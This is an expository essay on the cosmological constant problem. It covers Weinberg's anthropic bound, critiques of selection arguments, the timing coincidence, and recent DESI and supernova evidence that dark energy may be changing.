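When the Higgs field settled into its present state in the early universe, the energy of empty space dropped by an amount comparable to $(100 \text{ GeV})^4$. A constant term that cancels the energy to 55 digits today therefore can't have cancelled it before the drop.

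If nothing cancelled a positive vacuum energy that large, the universe would double in size every 0.2 nanoseconds. Anything more than about 8 centimetres away would recede faster than light.

### Zero by symmetry or small by selection

Until 1998 astronomers knew only that the vacuum energy was no larger than roughly the critical density, the density that makes space flat. Many physicists thought that an unknown symmetry probably made it exactly zero. Supersymmetry was a partial model for this, because it makes the vacuum energy zero in a world without gravity if every particle has the same mass as its partner. Real particles don't have partners of equal mass, so a different symmetry would be needed, and nobody had a convincing candidate.

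In 1987 Steven Weinberg published a different argument. A galaxy starts as a cloud of matter slightly denser than its surroundings. The cloud expands with the rest of the universe until its own gravity stops the expansion and makes it collapse. If vacuum energy takes over first, the cloud never stops expanding. Weinberg calculated that it collapses only if the vacuum density satisfies

$$\rho_V < \frac{500}{729}\,\rho\,\delta^3$$

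where $\rho$ is the average density of matter at some early time and $\delta$ is the fraction by which the cloud exceeded the average at that time. (The result doesn't depend on which early time we choose, because $\delta$ grows as $\rho$ falls.) The bound works out at about 3.3 times the average density of matter at the moment when the galaxy would have formed.

In 1987, astronomers knew of very distant quasars, the bright centres of some galaxies, so some galaxies must have formed early. If these galaxies formed when distances in the universe were 5.5 times smaller than now, matter was then about 166 times denser, and the vacuum density could be up to about 550 times the present density of matter.

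Weinberg saw no reason for the vacuum energy to be far below this bound if the need for galaxies was the only thing keeping it small, so he expected it not to be zero. He also warned that counts of distant galaxies might rule out every value within a factor of 10 or 100 of the bound, in which case the selection effect would not explain why the vacuum energy is small.

The measured energy density of empty space is about 2.2 times that of matter, or roughly 1/250 of the bound. By Weinberg's rule of thumb, this is slightly too low. But the bound applies to the earliest and densest clouds, and a universe with a density near the bound would have very few galaxies. A fair test must account for how many galaxies form at each value.

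### From a bound to a probability

The bound itself needs no prior. Galaxies exist, so the vacuum energy must be low enough for them to have formed. To say what value an observer should expect, Weinberg had to assume more:

1. The vacuum energy takes different values in many separate regions of space, or in many universes.
2. Within the narrow range that allows galaxies, each value is equally common.
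3. A region with more vacuum energy turns less of its matter into galaxies.
4. The number of observers is proportional to the matter in galaxies, and we are typical observers.

The probability of observing a density $\rho_V$ is then

$$P(\rho_V) \propto p(\rho_V)\,F(\rho_V)$$

where $p$ is the prior and $F$ is the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. With a uniform prior, small values are rare simply because they occupy a small part of the range. Large values are rare because almost no galaxies form. Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg carried out this calculation shortly before the supernova results of 1998. The probability of a value as small as the one astronomers then found is between 5% and 12%, depending on how uneven the early universe was. The value is therefore somewhat low for a typical observer, but not suspiciously so.

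Uniform priors are often hard to justify, but Weinberg had a better reason than most for using one. The total vacuum energy is a sum of large positive and negative contributions, and usually nothing makes zero a special value for such a sum. The values that allow galaxies span less than $10^{-50}$ of the range the contributions could cover, and almost any smooth distribution is nearly uniform over such a small interval.

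If zero is special after all, the argument changes. Suppose the prior is log-uniform and extends 60 powers of ten below the measured density. Nearly all observers would then have a vacuum energy too small to detect, and the chance of a value at least as large as ours would be only about 2%.

The argument also assumes that only the vacuum energy varies. By Weinberg's formula, if the clouds in the early universe had ten times their actual excess density, galaxies could form with a thousand times as much vacuum energy. In a collection of universes where both vary, most observers might see far more vacuum energy than we do. Sivanandam's *Is the Cosmological Coincidence a Problem?* (2012) raises a similar worry about selection arguments that vary dark energy but hold the rest of astrophysics fixed.

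### What the supernovae decided

In 1998 two teams measured the distances of exploding stars called type Ia supernovae. After a few corrections, these explosions all have nearly the same peak brightness, so one that looks faint must be far away. One team found that the distant ones were 10% to 15% farther away than they would be in a universe with little matter and no vacuum energy, which meant that the expansion of the universe had to be accelerating.

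The result was not a complete surprise to everyone. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the cosmologist Joshua Frieman had been studying the possibility of a "missing energy" for several years. He and a colleague began planning a workshop on it in 1997. Only a few dozen people signed up at first, but everyone wanted to come after the announcements.

A symmetry that makes the vacuum energy exactly zero can't explain the acceleration by itself. That strengthened the case for Weinberg's selection effect. We can estimate by how much if we compare it with an unknown mechanism that makes the vacuum energy small but not zero, with a log-uniform prior over 60 powers of ten. The measured value lies between a tenth of the critical density and the full critical density. The probability of a value in that range is about 1.7% under the unknown mechanism, while the calculation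 by Martel and his colleagues implies 6% to 15% under the selection effect. The Bayes factor for the selection effect is therefore between about 4 and 9.

Supporters of the selection effect can get a much larger factor in its favor by comparing it with a weaker alternative. The observed value favors the selection effect by more than $10^{120}$ to 1 over a single universe in which all values up to the Planck density are equally likely. But almost any theory that makes a small value likely would gain roughly the same factor, including theories nobody has thought of yet. The selection effect also requires many regions with different vacuum energies, which nobody has observed.

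In *Screams for Explanation*, Hossenfelder grants that the agreement with observation is interesting, but argues that the calculation only replaces guessing the value with guessing a probability distribution. She adds that no measurement can rule out this new guess, because it is probabilistic. She would welcome a rule for calculating the constants from a smaller set of numbers, but thinks physicists could then present the calculation without mentioning probability.

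She is right that the distribution is a guess, but it is much less specific than a guess at the value, because it only has to be smooth near zero. A measurement could also have counted heavily against Weinberg's argument. If astronomers had shown that the vacuum energy was less than a thousandth of its actual value, the probability of such a small value would have been about 1 in 10,000, and few people would now take the argument seriously.

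### Can a constant just be a constant?

Bianchi and Rovelli think the acceleration of the universe needs no explanation beyond general relativity. The most general form of Einstein's equations at low energies contains both Newton's constant and the cosmological constant. Physicists measure Newton's constant without asking why it has its value. They had no good reason to leave out the cosmological constant, so Bianchi and Rovelli would have found a value of zero more puzzling than the one astronomers measured.

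Einstein is supposed to have called the cosmological constant his greatest blunder. The familiar explanation is that it spoiled the beauty of his theory, but Bianchi and Rovelli take the blunder to be his failure to predict the expansion of the universe. In 1917 he wanted a universe that neither expanded nor contracted. That required the constant to balance the density of matter exactly, and even then the slightest disturbance would have upset the balance. If he had not insisted on a static universe, he could have predicted the expansion. His 1917 model is also a case where a finely tuned value did belong to a wrong theory.

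They argue that the enormous estimates are a problem for particle physics, not cosmology. General relativity with a small constant fits the observations, while particle theory's account of the same constant is wrong by at least 55 orders of magnitude. They think it would be odd to doubt general relativity with the constant because particle theory's account fails.

Short-lived pairs of electrons and positrons affect the weight of atoms, yet similar pairs in empty space seem to have no comparable effect on the expansion of the universe. In an atom, the pairs slightly change the electric energy of the nucleus, and this energy makes up a different share of the mass in aluminium and in platinum. If this change did not gravitate, the two metals would fall at slightly different rates. Experimenters found no difference to about one part in a trillion, which shows that the change gravitates as expected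 to about one part in a million.

Bianchi and Rovelli conclude that vacuum energy does not gravitate and only changes in it do. One of their arguments, that a box of empty space would otherwise be too heavy to push, seems to fail because a substance's resistance to being pushed depends on its density plus its pressure, which cancel for vacuum energy. Their objection to the calculation of vacuum energy is better. It assumes flat space-time, although a large vacuum energy would curve space-time strongly. The usual defence is that any small patch is nearly flat. They reply that the cosmological constant shows its effect only over very large distances, where that approximation is no longer accurate.

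Despite their title, Bianchi and Rovelli find the naturalness argument convincing as a sign that particle physics is missing something. They deny only that the missing piece has to explain cosmic acceleration. A physicist who agrees with them should still become more confident that there is an undiscovered theory of how quantum fields gravitate.

*Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk, 2022) places this position among six kinds of explanation. The constant could come from a change to particle physics, be simply a constant of nature, or be the effect of a new form of energy that may vary. It could also come from a correction to general relativity, from errors in how cosmologists model a lumpy universe, or from a selection effect among many universes. The paper describes the appeal to particle physics as a promise of a future explanation,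 and the appeal to a constant of nature as perhaps a claim that none is needed.

To judge such proposals, they ask whether a line of research is risky, meaning that new data could conflict with it, and constrained, meaning that researchers have only a few permitted ways to respond to a conflict. Their model is the study of planetary motion under Newton's law of gravity. Astronomers who found a discrepancy could look for an unseen body or improve their approximations, but they changed the law only as a last resort. Because so few repairs were permitted, each successful one was strong evidence for the theory, and when no permitted repair worked, that failure was informative too.

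A plain constant does well by this standard because it is one number, and supernovae, galaxy maps and the radiation left over from the Big Bang could each have given a different value for it. A theory in which dark energy can vary in any way does worse, because it could fit almost any result.

Koberinski and colleagues are sceptical about the selection effect. Cosmologists have to assume that our position in space is fairly typical, since they could hardly interpret their observations otherwise, but nothing comparable justifies assuming that we are typical among observers in many universes. Koberinski and colleagues would therefore treat Weinberg's result as a plausible constraint that motivates a solution, not as a prediction. That seems right for the bound. But the claim that the value should be near the bound and not at zero was a prediction, and it was riskier than predicting zero.

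### Why now?

Matter thins out as the universe expands and vacuum energy doesn't, so their densities were equal only once, about 3.5 billion years ago. They were extremely different long before that and will be again far in the future. It looks like a coincidence that we live so near the time when they were equal.

How surprising this is depends on how we pick a random moment. Given the densities measured today, matter and vacuum energy are within a factor of ten of each other from about 3.6 to 21.7 billion years after the Big Bang. The table gives the chance that a random moment falls in that period.

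| How we choose the moment | Chance that the densities are within a factor of ten |
|---|---|
| Equal weight to each year, up to today | 74% |
| Equal weight to each year, up to 100 billion years | 18% |
| Equal weight to each year, up to 10 trillion years | 0.2% |
| Equal weight to each factor of ten, from the Planck time to today | 1% |

Cosmologists usually plot the history of the universe on a logarithmic scale, where the crossing is a narrow band. Bianchi and Rovelli see no reason to treat equal distances on such a plot as equally probable. If we count ordinary years up to now, the coincidence disappears. Sivanandam makes the same comparison but points out that the puzzle returns if we ask why we don't live in the far future. Since the future has no end, the chance of living near the crossing falls to zero on either scale. Bianchi and Rovelli reply that every moment in an endless future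 counts as early, so it makes no sense to imagine picking one at random.

A better method is to ask when observers are likely to exist. Charles Lineweaver and Chas Egan estimated when planets like the Earth form and allowed four billion years for observers to evolve. As Sivanandam reports, they found that 68% of such observers appear earlier than we did and 32% later, so our time is typical. The result holds if observers take up to ten billion years to evolve, but it could fail if most take much longer or don't live on rocky planets.

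Sivanandam prefers to ask when someone could measure the ratio of vacuum energy density to matter density. Astronomers detect vacuum energy by watching distant objects move apart. Early in the universe's history, an observer can see only a small region. Much later, the acceleration has carried everything outside the observer's galaxy cluster out of sight. The number of useful objects peaks near the time when the two densities are equal, so most measurements of their ratio should find it close to 1. He presents this as an illustration, not a precise probability.

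These answers take the size of the vacuum energy as given and explain why we see it alongside a similar density of matter. They don't explain why the two densities became equal after billions of years instead of after a nanosecond. Weinberg's selection effect helps explain this timing, because galaxies have to form before vacuum energy dominates. Stars and planets follow soon after galaxies, so observers should appear within a few powers of ten of the time when the densities are equal. The coincidence therefore adds little to the case for a missing theory once we account for when observers can live.

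### Signs that dark energy may be changing

"Dark energy" is the general name for whatever makes the expansion accelerate. If it is vacuum energy, its density never changes. Researchers test this with the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, called $w$, which is exactly −1 for a constant. They usually allow $w$ to vary in a simple way:

$$w = w_0 + w_a(1 - a)$$

Here $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today, $w_0$ is the present value of $w$, and $w_a$ describes how $w$ has changed. A cosmological constant requires $w_0 = -1$ and $w_a = 0$.

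In March 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes cosmologists' disagreement about the result. Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" by it. George Efstathiou notes that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but says he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong.

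The strength of the evidence has depended on which supernova collection researchers combine with the DESI maps and the background radiation. In 2025, three collections gave 2.8, 3.8 and 4.2 standard errors. Researchers have since improved the brightness calibration for one collection and the estimated masses of the supernovae's home galaxies for the other two. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three figures are now about 3.2, 3.4 and 3.2. The largest fell by about one standard error, even though the results from supernovae alone barely changed.

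Camilleri and colleagues merged two of the collections into one set of 2,884 supernovae. Combined with the other data, this set gives $w_0 = -0.86 \pm 0.04$ and $w_a = -0.60 \pm 0.18$, which is 3.3 standard errors from the values for constant dark energy. If dark energy were constant, random errors would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand tries.

Their Bayesian comparison gives much weaker support for changing dark energy, with a Bayes factor of only about 1.6. The best values of $w_0$ and $w_a$ fit the data several hundred times as well as a constant does. But the researchers allowed $w_0$ to range from −3 to −0.4 and $w_a$ from −3 to 2, and by a rough calculation only about one part in 650 of that range fits well, so the two factors nearly cancel. Halving both ranges around the best values would raise the Bayes factor to about 6, but the narrower ranges would need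 a justification independent of the data.

Other surveys give similar results. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, used three kinds of measurement from the Dark Energy Survey in Chile. They found that dark energy differed from a constant by 2.2 standard errors with that survey alone, and by 3.0 after adding DESI and the background radiation. When they left out each type of data in turn, the figure stayed between 2.3 and 3.2, and it was 2.6 without any supernovae. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026), which used images from a different telescope, also favours $w_0$ above −1 and $w_a$ below 0.

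These results are not independent, because most of them use the same DESI maps or background radiation data. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant change in DESI's data alone, and a change of 2.8 standard errors when the background radiation data are added. About half the uncertainty in supernova distances comes from possible systematic errors, which don't behave like random ones, so Camilleri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the number of standard errors.

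The same data may have a different cause. Afshordi (2026), in *Does the Universe Run on a Different G?*, explores the possibility that gravity is slightly weaker when it acts on the universe as a whole than in the solar system. This requires one new number instead of two. He points out that $w_0$ and $w_a$ describe how dark energy might behave but not what would set their values.

The first dark energy results from DESI's full five-year survey should appear in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*.

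### If the value is not constant

The new measurements would weaken Bianchi and Rovelli's case the most, because it rests on a constant that general relativity already contains. A changing density would require either a new field or a change to the theory of gravity. Hossenfelder's objection would not apply, because this would be an ordinary conflict between theory and data rather than a complaint about the size of a number.

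The old idea that a symmetry forces the vacuum energy to zero would become viable again. As Abbott and colleagues explain, if some principle makes the true vacuum energy zero or negligible, the acceleration could come from a field that has not yet settled into its lowest-energy state. The 1998 discovery would then have ruled out only the assumption that nothing else could drive the acceleration. But the new field would introduce another small number. To change this slowly, it would need particles with a mass of around $10^{-33}$ electronvolts, and quantum corrections would make that mass far larger unless a symmetry protected it.

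The simplest field of this kind also doesn't match the data. With the values from Camilleri and colleagues, $w$ was below −1 until about 3.5 billion years ago and has been above it since. Abbott and colleagues note that an ordinary single field can't cross −1. A crossing would require something more complicated, such as a field that interacts with dark matter or a modified theory of gravity.

Some version of Weinberg's bound would still hold, because galaxies need dark energy to be weak while they form, whether or not it changes afterwards. The probability of 5% to 12% would no longer apply, because it is based on a constant that varies between regions but not over time. A theorist could add a slowly changing field to each region, but Weinberg's argument gives no reason to expect one.

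Taken at face value, the new measurements mean that the density of dark energy has fallen by about 5% in the last 3.5 billion years. That decline would not explain why the vacuum energy is so small, because the contributions from known particles would still have to cancel to about 55 digits.
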